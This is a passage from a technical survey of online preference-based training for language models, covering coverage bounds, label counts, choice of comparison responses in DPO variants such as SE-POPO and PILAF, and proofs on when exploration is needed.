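Here φ(x,y) is a list of d known features of the response, and θ is the vector of their weights. The target policy has weights θ*, whose length is at most R. The learner estimates θ*, and ε is the distance between the estimate and θ*.

Features let a model learn about responses it has not seen. Song and colleagues describe three responses with features (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1), which the starting policy gives equally often. Suppose their rewards are 0, 1 and 2, β = 1, and the data compare only the first two. If DPO learns the reward gap between those two correctly, the features also determine the reward of the third. The probabilities then become 9%, 24% and 67%. Both responses in the data, including the preferred one, have become less likely because probability has moved to a better, unlabelled response.

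The feature-based coverage measure that Kim and colleagues use takes this into account. It is the variance of responses under the target policy divided by their variance under the policy that supplies the data, in the feature direction where that ratio is largest. In the earlier example, A, B and C start with probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%. If their rewards depend on one feature with values 0, ½ and 1, the variance is 0.029 under the starting policy and 0.129 under the solution. The ratio is 4.4, compared with 60 for the largest probability ratio.

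One proof shows that no method can always do better than an error of order √(C/n) from a fixed dataset of n pairs sampled from π₀. In the worst case, π₀ rarely gives the responses that the learner has to tell apart, so only about one pair in C is informative about them. If the data come from another model, that model's coverage replaces C in the bound.

With fresh batches, C changes. Let C(r) be the worst coverage of any policy within a distance r of the target, and let s be the squared error that one batch would leave if coverage were perfect. The error after the next batch is then at most

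√(s × C(r))

C(r) is at most e^(2r), so it falls quickly towards 1 as the policy approaches the target. A smaller error therefore improves the coverage of the next batch, which reduces the error again. The following table treats the bounds as exact, with C(r) = e^(2r), s = 0.01 and an initial distance of 2.3.

| Batches so far | Coverage of the policy that supplied the latest batch | Error with fresh batches | Error with as many labels from the starting policy |
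|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 7.4 | 0.27 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 1.7 | 0.13 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 1.3 | 0.11 | 0.50 |

A developer would need about 58 batches of data from the starting policy to match the third row's error of 0.13. Fresh batches also reach a limit, because coverage is nearly perfect from the fourth on and only a larger batch can reduce the error much further.

### Counting the labels

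Learning from a fixed dataset takes on the order of C/ε² labels. Kim and colleagues summarise the number needed with fresh batches as C·ln(1/ε). If C = 100 and ε = 0.01, and constants are ignored, that is 1,000,000 labels for a fixed dataset and about 460 for fresh batches.

The second figure counts only the labels needed to overcome poor coverage. The full bound is the larger of a term like this and R²/ε², because noisy labels limit precision even when coverage is perfect. The extra term is 10,000 with R = 1, but coverage can be as bad as 100 only if R is at least 2.3. At R = 2.3 the term is about 53,000, a nineteenth of the fixed-data figure. The shorter formula gives less than a two-thousandth.

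Once ε is small, both totals grow as 1/ε² and their ratio approaches C/R². The saving can still be very large, because C may grow exponentially with R. At R = 5, C can reach 22,000, which makes the ratio about 880.

The proof rests on several conditions:

- Each batch must be large enough for the current coverage. If the batches in the table were a tenth of the size, the bound after the first one would be 3.2, worse than the 2.3 it started from, and the argument would never get going.
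- The judge must follow the Bradley–Terry model with the true rewards. If it has preferences of its own, the policy converges to those.
- Some choice of θ must describe the target policy exactly. Otherwise an error remains that more labels do not remove.
- The target policy's responses must vary in every feature direction, and rewards must stay within a fixed range.

The constants are too large for developers to use the theorem to decide how many labels to collect. With rewards scaled so that βR = 1, the batch size includes a factor of 52e⁴, or about 2,800, before accounting for the number of features.

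The theorem gives some guidance on how to divide the labels between rounds. The batch needed to shrink the error by a given factor is proportional to C(r)/r². With C(r) = e^(2r), this ratio is 19 at a distance of r = 2.3, 7 at r = 1 and about 10,000 at r = 0.01. If coverage improves fast enough, a developer can start with a large batch, use smaller ones for the next few rounds, and finish with another large one for precision.

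### Choosing half the data in advance

The lower bound applies to pairs sampled from the starting policy, so a developer who knew the relevant features could assemble a better fixed dataset. Kim and colleagues show how to do this with G-optimal design, a statistical method that chooses which measurements to take so as to minimize the largest uncertainty about any prediction.

Preference labels reveal only differences between responses to the same prompt. To compute the preferential G-optimal design, the developer therefore first finds the best mix of responses for each prompt and measures every response's features relative to the average of that mix, then calculates how often to use each prompt. The developer can do all of this before training because it requires no labels.

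Training takes two rounds, each with half its pairs from the current policy and half from the design. In the first round, the design's half keeps the estimate from being badly wrong about any response, so the updated policy covers the target policy well. In the second round, the updated policy's half makes the estimate precise where the target policy's responses vary. The number of labels is of order dR²/ε², with no coverage term, although the error ε is measured here with less weight on features that hardly vary under the target policy.

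Fixed data can therefore provide much of the information needed if somebody chooses them to cover every feature, and the on-policy half is needed for only two rounds. For a language model, the design is mainly a theoretical result because it requires knowing the features in advance and searching all possible responses to every prompt. It may also call for responses that the starting policy would almost never write, so somebody would have to produce them another way.

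### Experiments with on-policy DPO

Kim and colleagues tested repeated on-policy training on language models, but not the design itself. For summarisation, they trained a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model on labels from a 6.9-billion-parameter reward model. One version trained for five rounds, with two new responses per prompt in each round, while the other made five passes over the first round's data. On average over five runs, the on-policy version kept improving, while the fixed-data version levelled off early and got worse after the first pass.

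For general chat, they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with several methods. Preference distillation resembles DPO but learns from the judge's estimated probability of a win instead of a single win or loss. REBEL, the regression method from the dialogue experiments, penalizes distance from the previous round's policy, and a calibrated version corrects for the resulting drift. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, in percent. Before this training, the model scored 32.0.

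| Method | Fixed data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 41.3 | 39.8 | 43.2 | 45.4 | – | – |
| Preference distillation | 36.5 | 37.9 | 41.4 | 44.0 | – | – |
| REBEL | 33.9 | 40.8 | 43.0 | 43.8 | 43.6 | 42.9 |
| Calibrated REBEL | – | 39.0 | 42.2 | 42.7 | 43.9 | 44.1 |

The fixed-data runs made one pass over their data for each on-policy round. After three rounds, on-policy DPO led by 4.2 points. But it received new labels in every round, while fixed-data DPO reused the same ones, so the experiment does not show how much each label helped. The scores also don't establish that better coverage caused the gain, which would take separate tests. Fixed-data DPO scored higher on two other benchmarks, with 65.6 against 64.5 on ARC, a set of science questions, and 57.2 against 55.5 on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions.

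In theory, running REBEL for K rounds has the same effect as dividing β by K, so its penalty weakens with each round. REBEL's decline after the third round fits this prediction, but the drop was less than a point, and the calibrated version finished only 1.2 points ahead.

### The first batch

The first batch always comes from the starting policy, and Kim and colleagues need it to contain at least on the order of C labels. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey, makes a similar point about practice, describing on-policy preference training as mostly reshaping what a model already produces and less as a way of adding new kinds of response.

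In the three-response example, C appears in about two of every hundred pairs, so a few hundred pairs are enough to start the process. If C's starting probability were one in a million, a first batch of 1,000 pairs would miss it 99.8% of the time. The next batch would come from a policy that had learned only to prefer B to A. C could become more likely only if it shared features with B, or if the developer searched for responses that the policy almost never gives.

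## Proofs on what to compare a response with

How much information a preference label provides depends on both responses in the pair, so the source of the comparison response matters. Even a batch of excellent responses can yield labels with little information if the judge compared each one with a response that was bound to lose.

### What one label reveals

Suppose rewards are linear, r(x,y) = θ·φ(x,y), with known features φ and unknown weights θ. Let z be the difference between the features of the two responses. A Bradley–Terry judge prefers the first with probability p = σ(θ·z). Write L = 1 if the first response wins and L = 0 if it loses. The derivative of the label's log-probability with respect to θ is

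(L − p)z

This is the pull that the label exerts on the estimate. At the true weights the pulls average to zero, and their variance is the Fisher information, the standard measure of how precisely data can pin down a parameter. L has variance p(1 − p), so for a single feature the information in one label is

p(1 − p) × z²

Information adds up over labels, and with many labels the standard error of the estimate is one over the square root of the total information. *PILAF* (Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2025) proves a version for reward models that need not be linear, with the difference between the two rewards' gradients in place of z.

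The first factor, p(1 − p), shrinks as the result becomes predictable.

| Reward gap | Better response wins | p(1 − p) | Labels for a standard error of 1 on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 4 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 10 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0066 | 150 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.000045 | 22,000 |

For a gap g the last column is exactly 2 + e^g + e^(−g), so it grows exponentially.

The second factor, z², causes a label to give almost no information in the opposite case, when the two responses are nearly identical. Their rewards are then nearly equal, so p(1 − p) is close to its maximum, but z² is close to zero. With one feature whose true weight is 1, estimating the weight with a standard error of 1 takes 400 labels if the responses differ by 0.1 in that feature, and 220 if they differ by 10. The best difference is about 2.4, which takes 2.3 labels on average, and the better response then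 wins 92% of the time.

Feng and colleagues recommend comparing pairs of responses that are similar in quality but have very different gradients. Such pairs exist only when rewards depend on several features, so that two responses can get the same reward for different reasons. For example, a short, exact answer might get the same reward as a long, friendly one.

### The same policy with different comparison responses

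The three-response example shows how the two factors trade off. Suppose the current policy is the solution found earlier, which gives A 13% of the time, B 27% and C 60%. The rewards depend on one feature, and the developer wants to estimate its weight with a standard error of 10% of its value. In the last column of the following table, the rewards and β are both multiplied by five, which leaves the policy unchanged.

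| Pair | Same response twice | Labels, rewards 0, 1, 2 | Labels, rewards 0, 5, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy and starting policy | 15% | 350 | 1,850 |
| Two samples from the current policy | 45% | 690 | 1,500 |
| Current policy and greedy response C | 60% | 920 | 2,200 |
| Always C and B | 0% | 510 | 600 |
| Always C and A | 0% | 240 | 22,000 |

With small rewards, the starting policy is the best of the three sampled options because its responses differ most from the current ones. With large rewards, a second sample from the current policy does better, because more than half of the starting policy's pairs are C against A, whose result is almost certain. Picking both responses by hand can require fewer labels than either, but only for somebody who already knows roughly what the rewards are, since the pair that needs the fewest labels in one column needs by far the most in the other.

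Long texts rarely repeat word for word, but a policy that has settled on one way of answering produces near-repeats, so z is small for most pairs.

### One fixed comparison response

The simplest choice is to compare every response with the same one. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) uses this approach to turn preferences back into numerical rewards, so that any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can train on them. Its method, P2R (preference-to-reward), compares trajectories, which are full records of the states and actions in one attempt at a task.

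1. Act at random once, and keep the resulting trajectory τ₀ as the comparison for everything that follows.
2. Keep a set of reward functions that fit the labels so far.
3. When the learning algorithm needs the reward of a trajectory τ, check whether all functions in the set roughly agree on how much better τ is than τ₀.
4. If they do, return that figure and ask nothing.
5. If they don't, ask the judge m times to compare τ with τ₀, and convert the share of wins into a reward gap by inverting σ. Return the gap, and drop the functions that no longer fit.

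If τ wins 88 of 100 comparisons, the estimated gap is log(88/12), or 2.0. The estimate becomes unreliable when the gap is large. With a true gap of 5, there is a 51% chance that τ wins all 100, and the estimate is then whatever upper limit the method imposes. One loss would give an estimate of 4.6, and two would give 3.9.

Wang and colleagues prove that the learning algorithm needs no more attempts at the task than if it had observed rewards directly. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the number of questions for the judge is at most

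d²/(α²g²)

Here d is the eluder dimension of the set of reward functions, g is the error in rewards that the learning algorithm can tolerate, and α is the smallest slope of σ over all possible reward gaps. The number of attempts does not appear, so an algorithm that needs a million attempts may need only a few thousand labels.

α depends on the range of rewards. In a task of T steps with up to one unit of reward per step, the total rewards of two trajectories can differ by T. The factor 1/α² is 26 for T = 1, about 23,000 for T = 5 and about 490 million for T = 10. Part of this factor appears to come from the proof, which does not use the fact that nearly certain labels also vary less. By the information formula, a factor of 1/α should be enough, but that is still 22,000 at T = 10.

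Wang and colleagues prove that the best policy may be impossible to identify even if the judge always picks the better trajectory. The judge's choices show the order of the results but not how much better one is than another, and a learner needs to know that to choose between a certain middling result and a gamble on a good one.

### Pairing the greedy response with a challenger

In research on contextual dueling bandits, the main problem is choosing both responses. In each round, the learner sees a context, picks two responses and observes which one a noisy judge prefers. The loss in a round is usually the average amount by which the two responses fall short of the best one, so a perfect learner ends up comparing the best response with itself.

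The challenger that Verma and colleagues pair with the greedy response is the one with the highest value of

estimated reward + allowance for uncertainty

The allowance measures the remaining uncertainty in the reward difference between the challenger and the greedy response. It is large when few past pairs differed in the same way as these two. Suppose the greedy response has an estimated reward of 1.0, a second response has 0.8 with an allowance of 0.1, and a third has 0.3 with an allowance of 0.9. The third has the highest total, 1.2, so it becomes the challenger. If later labels reduce its allowance to 0.5, no other response has a total as high as 1.0, so the rule pairs the greedy response with itself.

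In a variant, the learner uses Thompson sampling, a common alternative to fixed allowances. It draws a random reward for each response from a normal distribution whose spread matches the uncertainty, then picks the response with the highest draw.

The proof for the first rule depends on the challenger having the highest total. The best response was a candidate for challenger, so any response chosen over it must have either a high reward or a large allowance. Verma and colleagues show that the loss in any round is at most about 1.5 times the allowance for the chosen pair. A round with a large loss is therefore also informative, which reduces later allowances. Their experiments use synthetic problems with a short list of options. With free text, the learner can't search every possible response for the highest total and would have to pick from a sample.

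The loss in each round also matters less to a developer collecting training data than it does in the theory. If the model serves no customers during labelling, a poor challenger may waste a label but harms nobody, whereas pairing the best response with itself always wastes one.

Xiong and colleagues apply the same division of labour to language models. Their main policy is the greedy one. The second policy, called the enhancer, maximises the uncertainty about how the two differ, within the set of policies that the labels have not yet ruled out as the best. Computing the enhancer exactly is not feasible for a language model, so they approximate it. One version uses the starting policy as the enhancer. Another samples several responses from the current policy, scores them and pairs the best with the worst.

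Best-and-worst pairs have large feature differences but also large reward gaps. They help when rewards span a narrow range, but their labels become predictable when the range is wide. They also take more computation. Feng and colleagues count eight generated and eight scored responses per pair in a typical set-up, compared with two of each for ordinary sampling.

### Why a weak comparison response can be so expensive

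Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, observe that the known bounds for online preference learning grow exponentially with R, the difference between the highest and lowest possible rewards. The proofs first bound the error in predicted win probabilities and then convert it into an error in rewards:

reward error ≈ preference error / σ′(reward gap)

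The slope σ′ equals p(1 − p), so the conversion multiplies the error by up to about e^R.

Suppose the best response has a reward of 10, the current policy's response has 8, and the comparison response has 0. The current response loses to the comparison response about once in 3,000 comparisons, and the best one about once in 22,000, so it takes thousands of labels to get any evidence that a better response exists. If the comparison response also has a reward of 8, the best response wins 88% of the time and the current one 50%, and a few dozen labels are enough to detect the difference.

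Chen and colleagues therefore see a weakness in drawing every comparison response from the starting policy, as Wu and colleagues and Xie and colleagues do. As the model improves, it wins nearly every comparison, even when its response is far from the best. Their argument covers the worst case, and they do not prove that such methods need exponentially many labels. A starting policy that sometimes gives good responses would still supply some informative pairs.

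### SE-POPO: raising the standard step by step

Comparing responses with those of a good policy makes the labels informative, but finding a good policy requires informative labels. SE-POPO, the method that Chen and colleagues propose, avoids this circularity by replacing the comparison policy at intervals.

1. Use the starting policy as the first comparison policy.
2. For N rounds, draw one response from the current policy and one from the comparison policy, obtain a label and refit the current policy.
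3. Make the result, a random choice among the N policies from those rounds, the new comparison policy.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about R times, and return the last result.

The inner loop (step 2) is called POPO. It refits by maximising DPO's log-likelihood plus a bonus:

α × (estimated rate at which the policy beats the comparison policy)

The bonus favours reward estimates under which a much better policy would exist, which leads the learner to try responses that might be good. Earlier methods used the estimated reward itself as the bonus. This one uses a win rate, which can't exceed 1, so once a response wins nearly every time, raising its estimated reward further adds almost nothing to the bonus.

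POPO has a bound on its total shortfall in win rate over N rounds, compared with the best policy. Apart from logarithms and a term for the KL penalty, the bound is √(dN), where d is the number of features that determine win probabilities. It does not contain R, because win rates lie between 0 and 1.

The remaining step is to get from win rates to rewards. Let y* be the best response, y the current policy's response and y′ the comparison response. Chen and colleagues prove that if y is at most 1 better than y′, then

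r(y*) − r(y) ≤ 20R × [P(y* beats y′) − P(y beats y′)]

The proof distinguishes three cases. Since y is at most 1 better than y′, it beats y′ at most 73% of the time.

- If y* beats y′ more than 80% of the time, the bracket is at least 0.05. The left side never exceeds R, so the inequality holds.
- If y beats y′ less than 45% of the time, the bracket is again at least 0.05, because y* wins at least half of its comparisons with y′.
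- Otherwise all the reward gaps involved lie between −0.5 and 1.5. The slope of σ is at least 0.149 there, so a difference in win rates translates into a reward difference at most 6.7 times as large.

The lemma applies once the comparison policy is within 1 of the best, because then nothing can be more than 1 better than it. When the comparison policy is far below the best, the best response beats it almost every time. POPO's result wins nearly as often, well above 73% of the time, so it must be more than 1 better than the comparison policy. With high probability, each interval therefore improves the comparison policy by at least 1, and after about R intervals it is close enough to the best for the lemma to apply.

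Each interval leaves an error of order R√(d/N). Errors add up over R intervals, and a failure can cost up to R in reward, which makes R³√(d/N) in total. To bring this below ε, each interval needs about dR⁶/ε² labels, so R intervals need

dR⁷/ε²

times the logarithm of the number of candidate reward functions. This answers a question that Xie and colleagues had left open, whether any efficient method could avoid exponential growth in R.

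Ignoring constants, R⁷ is larger than e^R for R between about 1.2 and 21.5. At R = 10, R⁷ is 10 million and e^R is about 22,000. Against a bound that grows as e^(2R), like the one for P2R, R⁷ is smaller once R exceeds about 6.6. The theorem shows that exponential growth is avoidable, but it gives no reason to expect savings at moderate reward ranges.

Two of the theorem's conditions are also hard to meet. First, β must be much smaller than 1/√N, which means well below 0.01 for 10,000 labels per interval, so the theorem in effect covers reward maximisation with hardly any penalty. Second, win probabilities must be linear in the d features, and Bradley–Terry probabilities generally aren't unless d is very large. Chen and colleagues extend the result by replacing d with a more general measure of complexity, but how that measure behaves for a language model is unknown.

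### What the SE-POPO experiments tested

For language models, Chen and colleagues dropped the part of the bonus that needs fresh samples from the policy being fitted. They prove that this omission changes the bonus by an amount proportional to β. The remaining part lowers the probability of the comparison responses. That probability tends to go to longer responses, and the trained model's answers were about 4% longer than DPO's.

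They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for three rounds, using a reward model of the same size to judge responses. The baselines were DPO without a bonus and Xie and colleagues' exploratory preference optimization (XPO), which has a bonus based on rewards. The table gives win rates after the third round, in percent. The first two columns are win rates against the model before training, as scored by the training judge, and the last is the usual length-corrected win rate.

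| Method | Held-out training prompts | AlpacaEval prompts | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 72.4 | 91.3 | 36.1 |
| XPO | 73.0 | 91.8 | 38.2 |
| SE-POPO | 73.3 | 92.4 | 40.1 |

SE-POPO leads DPO by about one point with the training judge and by four on AlpacaEval 2.0. But Chen and colleagues chose the size of SE-POPO's bonus based on AlpacaEval results, which probably inflates its score there. On nine academic benchmarks, SE-POPO came first on four, DPO on three and XPO on two.

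The experiments also did not test the theory's central idea, a comparison policy that improves at intervals, because in the code both responses in each pair come from the current policy. The methods in the table differ only in the bonus, which had zero weight in the third round for both XPO and SE-POPO.

A separate experiment with plain DPO tested the choice of comparison response. In the first version, both responses came from the latest policy. In the second, one came from the latest policy and the other from the starting policy. After two rounds, the win rates over the starting policy were almost equal, at 87.0% for the first version and 86.8% for the second. After three, they were 91.2% and 89.4%. The average rewards differed more, at −3.35 and −4.09 after two rounds.

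For the third round, the published table gives −2.63 with the latest policy and −0.02 with the starting policy, which would reverse the result. The two figures appear to be swapped, since the main results list −0.02 for DPO with both responses from the latest policy. If so, the experiment supports the argument. A model that has learned to beat the starting policy 90% of the time gains little from beating it again.

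### A successor with a different bonus

*Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) builds on POPO. Its method, DEPO, adds an allowance for uncertainty to the estimated reward gap inside the bonus. The allowance is large for pairs whose feature difference is unlike those of past pairs, much as in the dueling-bandit rule. The features are averages of the language model's activations, compressed to 512 numbers.

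If the collected pairs vary in every feature direction, the exploration term in their bound grows with √d instead of d. However, the bound also contains a factor e^(O(S)), where S is an upper limit on the length of the reward weights θ. It therefore grows exponentially with the scale of rewards even though it concerns win rates, whereas POPO's bound on win rates has no such factor.

With the same model, prompts and judge as Chen and colleagues, DEPO scored 41.6% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 40.1% for POPO and 36.1% for DPO, each with a reported spread of 0.6 to 0.7 points. On programming problems, where the preferences came from test cases, DEPO solved 18.8% of the medium ones and POPO solved 15.0%. The reason for these gains is unclear, because in the published formula with the default setting, the allowance for a typical pair is about 0.02, which hardly changes the bonus's effect on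 the policy.

Zhang and colleagues also varied the source of the comparison response. The third-round win rate was 92.5% and the average reward 0.21 when both responses came from the current policy, compared with 91.7% and −2.63 when the first came from the previous round's policy and the second from the starting policy. The difference is in the same direction as in the earlier experiment. But the starting-policy version's rewards after two and three rounds (−4.09 and −2.63) are identical to those of Chen and colleagues, although the training methods differ, so the two experiments may not be independent evidence.

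### Bounds for rewards between 0 and 1

Many papers assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1. This is a strong assumption under Bradley–Terry, where the scale of the rewards determines how predictable the judge's choices are. The largest possible gap is 1, so the best response beats the worst at most 73% of the time. This keeps p(1 − p) from falling below 0.197, so even the label with the most predictable result is 79% as informative as a toss-up between responses with the same z.

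If a judge picks the correct answer to an arithmetic question 99.9% of the time, the reward gap under Bradley–Terry is 6.9. Dividing all rewards by 7 would bring them into the range from 0 to 1, but the predicted win rate for the correct answer would then be only 73%. Restoring the right win rate would require multiplying by 7 again inside σ, which would bring the factor back into the bounds.

In proofs that assume a narrow range of rewards, the exponential factor looks like a small constant. Wu and colleagues have a factor e in their bound on the squared error of estimated reward gaps, which is the e^B of the two-batch method with B = 1. Verma and colleagues let rewards run from −1 to 1 and have a factor 1/κ in their regret bound, where κ is the smallest slope of σ. Reward gaps are then at most 2, so 1/κ is at most 9.5. It would be much larger for a wider range of rewards, and *Provably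 Efficient Online RLHF with One-Pass Reward Modeling* (2025) notes that the corresponding quantity in its analysis can grow exponentially with the size of the features and weights.

Wu and colleagues' guarantee with the starting policy as the comparison policy is therefore compatible with Chen and colleagues' objection, because it covers the case in which the starting policy is never so weak that it loses almost every comparison.

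### Pairs that speed up DPO

*The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization* (Shi, Zhou and Du, 2024) counts training steps, whereas the results so far count labels. It examines how fast the reward gaps implied by the policy converge to the true ones. It assumes that DPO's gradient is known exactly, as it would be with unlimited labels, that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that the policy stores a separate number for every response.

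If DPO draws pairs uniformly from all responses, the largest error after t steps is at most 0.588^t. On some problems with three responses, uniform pairs can shrink the error by at most a constant factor per step. With a mixed rule for drawing pairs, the bound is 0.611^(2^t − 1), so the exponent roughly doubles with each step. After five steps, the bound is about 0.07 with uniform pairs and 0.0000002 with the mixed rule.

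The mixed rule corrects for the shape of σ. When the implied gap between two responses is wrong by δ, DPO's gradient is roughly σ′(gap) × δ, so pairs with large gaps correct their errors too slowly. Drawing each pair with a frequency proportional to 1/σ′(gap) cancels this. And since

1/σ′(g) = 2 + e^g + e^(−g)

two simple sources are enough. Uniform pairs supply the constant 2. The other two terms come from pairs whose first response has a probability proportional to e^r and whose second has one proportional to e^(−r). The true rewards are unknown, so the rule uses those implied by the current policy.

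This advice conflicts with the information formula, because the rule draws more pairs with large reward gaps, whose labels are the least informative. Both results can hold because Shi and colleagues mostly treat win probabilities as known, so a predictable label doesn't reduce precision. The conflict is also mild when rewards lie between 0 and 1, since no pair then appears more than 27% more often than a pair with equal rewards. A pair with a reward gap of 10 would appear 5,500 times as often. For noisy gradients, they prove only that the error falls to about 14 times the noise level, provided the noise starts small.

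The version for language models draws both responses from the current policy for some pairs. For the rest, the first response comes from a policy moved further in the direction training has taken the model, and the second from a policy about halfway back to the starting policy. On a safety dataset, after three rounds, the model trained this way beat the starting policy 80.7% of the time, against 78.3% when both responses always came from the current policy and 78.7% when one came from the starting policy. On a set of general prompts, the figures were 84.4%, 83.5% and 82.1%, but this lead is smaller than the spread across the three runs of each method. The judge was a reward model that gave the exact probability of each preference instead of a single win or loss, so the tests leave out the noise that makes more labels necessary when the preference is predictable.

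### PILAF: one optimistic and one conservative response

Feng and colleagues derived nearly the same rule starting from a different question. DPO maximises the likelihood of the labels, but the developer wants a policy that scores well on the penalised objective with the true rewards. The gradients of these two objectives can point in different directions, so PILAF (policy-interpolated learning for aligned feedback) selects pairs for which they point in the same direction.

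Let r̂ be the reward implied by the current policy, β log(π/π₀). Half the pairs are two ordinary samples from π. In the other half, one response comes from each of these policies:

π⁺ ∝ π × exp(r̂)

π⁻ ∝ π × exp(−r̂)

In the example, π gives C 60% of the time, the optimistic policy π⁺ 84% and the conservative policy π⁻ 26%. When one response comes from π⁺ and the other from π⁻, the two are identical in 27% of pairs, compared with 45% for two ordinary samples. The developer then needs about 450 labels instead of 690 to find the weight to within 10%.

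Feng and colleagues prove that, with suitable weights on the prompts, DPO's gradient then points in the same direction as the true objective's, apart from an error that is small when the policy is nearly right. They also prove that the remaining noise is smallest in the directions where the objective is most sensitive.

But when the rewards are 0, 5 and 10, π⁺ gives C 99.7% of the time and π⁻ gives A 98.6% of the time. Finding the weight from these pairs alone would take about 14,000 labels, compared with 1,500 for ordinary samples. When rewards span a wide range, PILAF has the same weakness as the rule of Shi and colleagues.

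The method is simple to run. It generates each token from a weighted combination of the current and starting policies' scores. For π⁺, the current policy's scores have weight 1 + β and the starting policy's have weight −β. For π⁻, the weights are 1 − β and β. Half the pairs need both models, so generating responses takes 1.5 times as much compute as usual, while the number of labels stays the same.

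Feng and colleagues tested PILAF on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model with β = 0.1 and a reward model as the judge. In one setting, they alternated between collecting a large batch of labels and training on it. Their comparison covers the second round, because in the first the current and starting policies are the same and PILAF reduces to ordinary sampling. In the other setting, they collected new labels at every training step. The table shows the penalised objective, for which higher is better.

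| Source of the pair | Large batch: reward | KL | Objective | Every step: reward | KL | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy twice | −10.16 | 35.2 | −13.68 | −4.96 | 21.5 | −7.11 |
| Best and worst of eight | −10.13 | 32.4 | −13.37 | −5.54 | 12.4 | −6.77 |
| Current and starting policy | −10.51 | 22.9 | −12.80 | −6.42 | 16.5 | −8.96 |
| PILAF | −9.80 | 25.0 | −12.30 | −4.88 | 15.4 | −6.42 |

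PILAF achieved the best objective value in both settings. In the large-batch setting, it matched the other methods' final rewards with about 40% less training. When labels arrived at every step, its reward was almost the same as with two ordinary samples, and its advantage came from staying closer to the starting policy.

Comparing with the starting policy's responses came second in one setting and last in the other. That row also uses the modified loss of Xie and colleagues, so the source of the comparison response isn't the only difference. The best-and-worst row used the current policy's implied rewards to choose two responses, and the judge compared only those two. It generated eight responses per pair, which is more than twice as much sampling as PILAF.

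## Proofs on when exploration is needed

Xie and colleagues prove that online DPO, which draws both responses from the current policy and explores only passively, can make no progress for a number of rounds that grows exponentially with 1/β. Wu and colleagues study nearly the same procedure, a greedy policy that also makes no allowance for uncertainty, and prove that its regret grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. The two results are compatible because the first concerns what happens as β gets small, and the second what happens when training goes on long enough at a fixed β.

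### A good response that never appears

Xie and colleagues' example has one context and two responses. Response a has a reward of 1 and response b a reward of ½. The starting policy gives a with probability

ε = exp(−1/(8β))

The penalty for always giving a is β log(1/ε), which is 1/8 whatever β is. A policy that does this has an average reward at least 1/4 higher than the starting policy's, so the starting policy scores at least 1/8 lower on the penalised objective. With a smaller β, a response can be rarer and still be worth switching to.

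Online DPO begins at the starting policy. While every pair consists of b against b, the labels carry no information, because DPO's loss is log 2 per pair for every policy. Nothing in the data favours a change, so the learner may stay where it is. Each pair contains a with a probability of at most 2ε, and there is a chance of roughly 37% that 1/(2ε) rounds go by without one. That number of rounds is

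½ exp(1/(8β))

which is about 6 for β = 0.05 and about 134,000 for β = 0.01. DPO on a fixed dataset from the starting policy fails in the same way. So would the loop whose coverage improves from batch to batch, since its first batch would have to contain a.

The theorem requires β to be below 0.087, and many of the experiments described so far use β = 0.1. But the argument depends on the size of β relative to the rewards. If a and b had rewards of 10 and 5, the same argument with β = 0.1 would again give 134,000 rounds.

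The proof lets the learner keep the starting policy when the loss is tied. A learner that broke the tie the other way would try a immediately, and the bonuses described below do this systematically.

### The algorithms side by side

Wu and colleagues' algorithm follows the basic collection loop, one label at a time. To update the policy, it uses maximum likelihood to fit a reward to all the labels so far, then computes the exact solution for that reward. Online DPO merges these two steps into one. If the policies available to DPO are exactly the solutions for the candidate rewards, both methods produce the same policy.

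| Step | Online DPO | Wu and colleagues | XPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| First response | Current policy | Current policy | Current policy |
| Comparison response | Current policy | Starting policy | Starting policy |
| Fit to all labels so far | DPO loss | Reward by maximum likelihood, then exact solution | DPO loss and a bonus |
| Result covers | Every round's policy | Total over all rounds | Best policy from any round |

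The first two columns differ mainly in the comparison response. In the two-response example, even this difference is absent until a method samples response a, because the current policy is still the starting policy and both methods draw both responses from it. Until then, every reward function fits the labels equally well, and Wu and colleagues' method can stay at the starting policy as long as online DPO can.

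### Why the greedy policy has logarithmic regret

The proof begins with a property of the penalised objective. If the estimated reward is wrong, the shortfall of the resulting policy is at most

(1/β) × mean squared error of the reward

With β = 1, an error of 0.1 causes a shortfall of at most 0.01, and halving the error divides this bound by four. Without a penalty, the shortfall would be proportional to the error.

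This changes how the losses add up. After t informative labels, the squared error is of order 1/t and the error is of order 1/√t. Ignoring constants, the total squared error grows from about 7.5 over 1,000 rounds to about 14.4 over a million, while the total error grows from about 62 to about 2,000.

The bound averages the squared error over responses from a policy that lies between the estimated solution and the true one, but the learner has never sampled from that policy. The proof therefore uses the limit described earlier, which for rewards between 0 and 1 keeps each response's probability within a factor of exp(1/β) of its starting value. The probabilities that any two possibly optimal policies give a response thus differ by a factor of at most exp(2/β), and the proof multiplies by this factor to replace the unsampled policy with the current one.

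The same limit explains why a greedy learner does not get stuck permanently. In an ordinary bandit problem, a learner that always takes the option with the highest estimate may drop a good option after a few unlucky results and never try it again. Under the penalty, even the response with the lowest estimate keeps at least 37% of its starting probability when β = 1. The protection is much weaker when β = 0.1, because that response may keep only 1/22,000 of its starting probability.

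### How both results can hold

Wu and colleagues state their bound with a factor exp(1/β), and the full derivation gives

regret ≤ (4/β) exp(2/β + 1) × d × log(NT/δ)

Here d is the eluder dimension of the candidate reward functions, N is their number, T is the number of rounds and δ is the probability that the bound fails. The next table compares these factors with the number of rounds for which learning can fail in the two-response example.

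| β | Starting probability of a | Rounds without progress | exp(1/β) | (4/β) exp(2/β + 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 8% | 6 | 5 × 10^8 | 5 × 10^19 |
| 0.02 | 0.2% | 260 | 5 × 10^21 | 1 × 10^46 |
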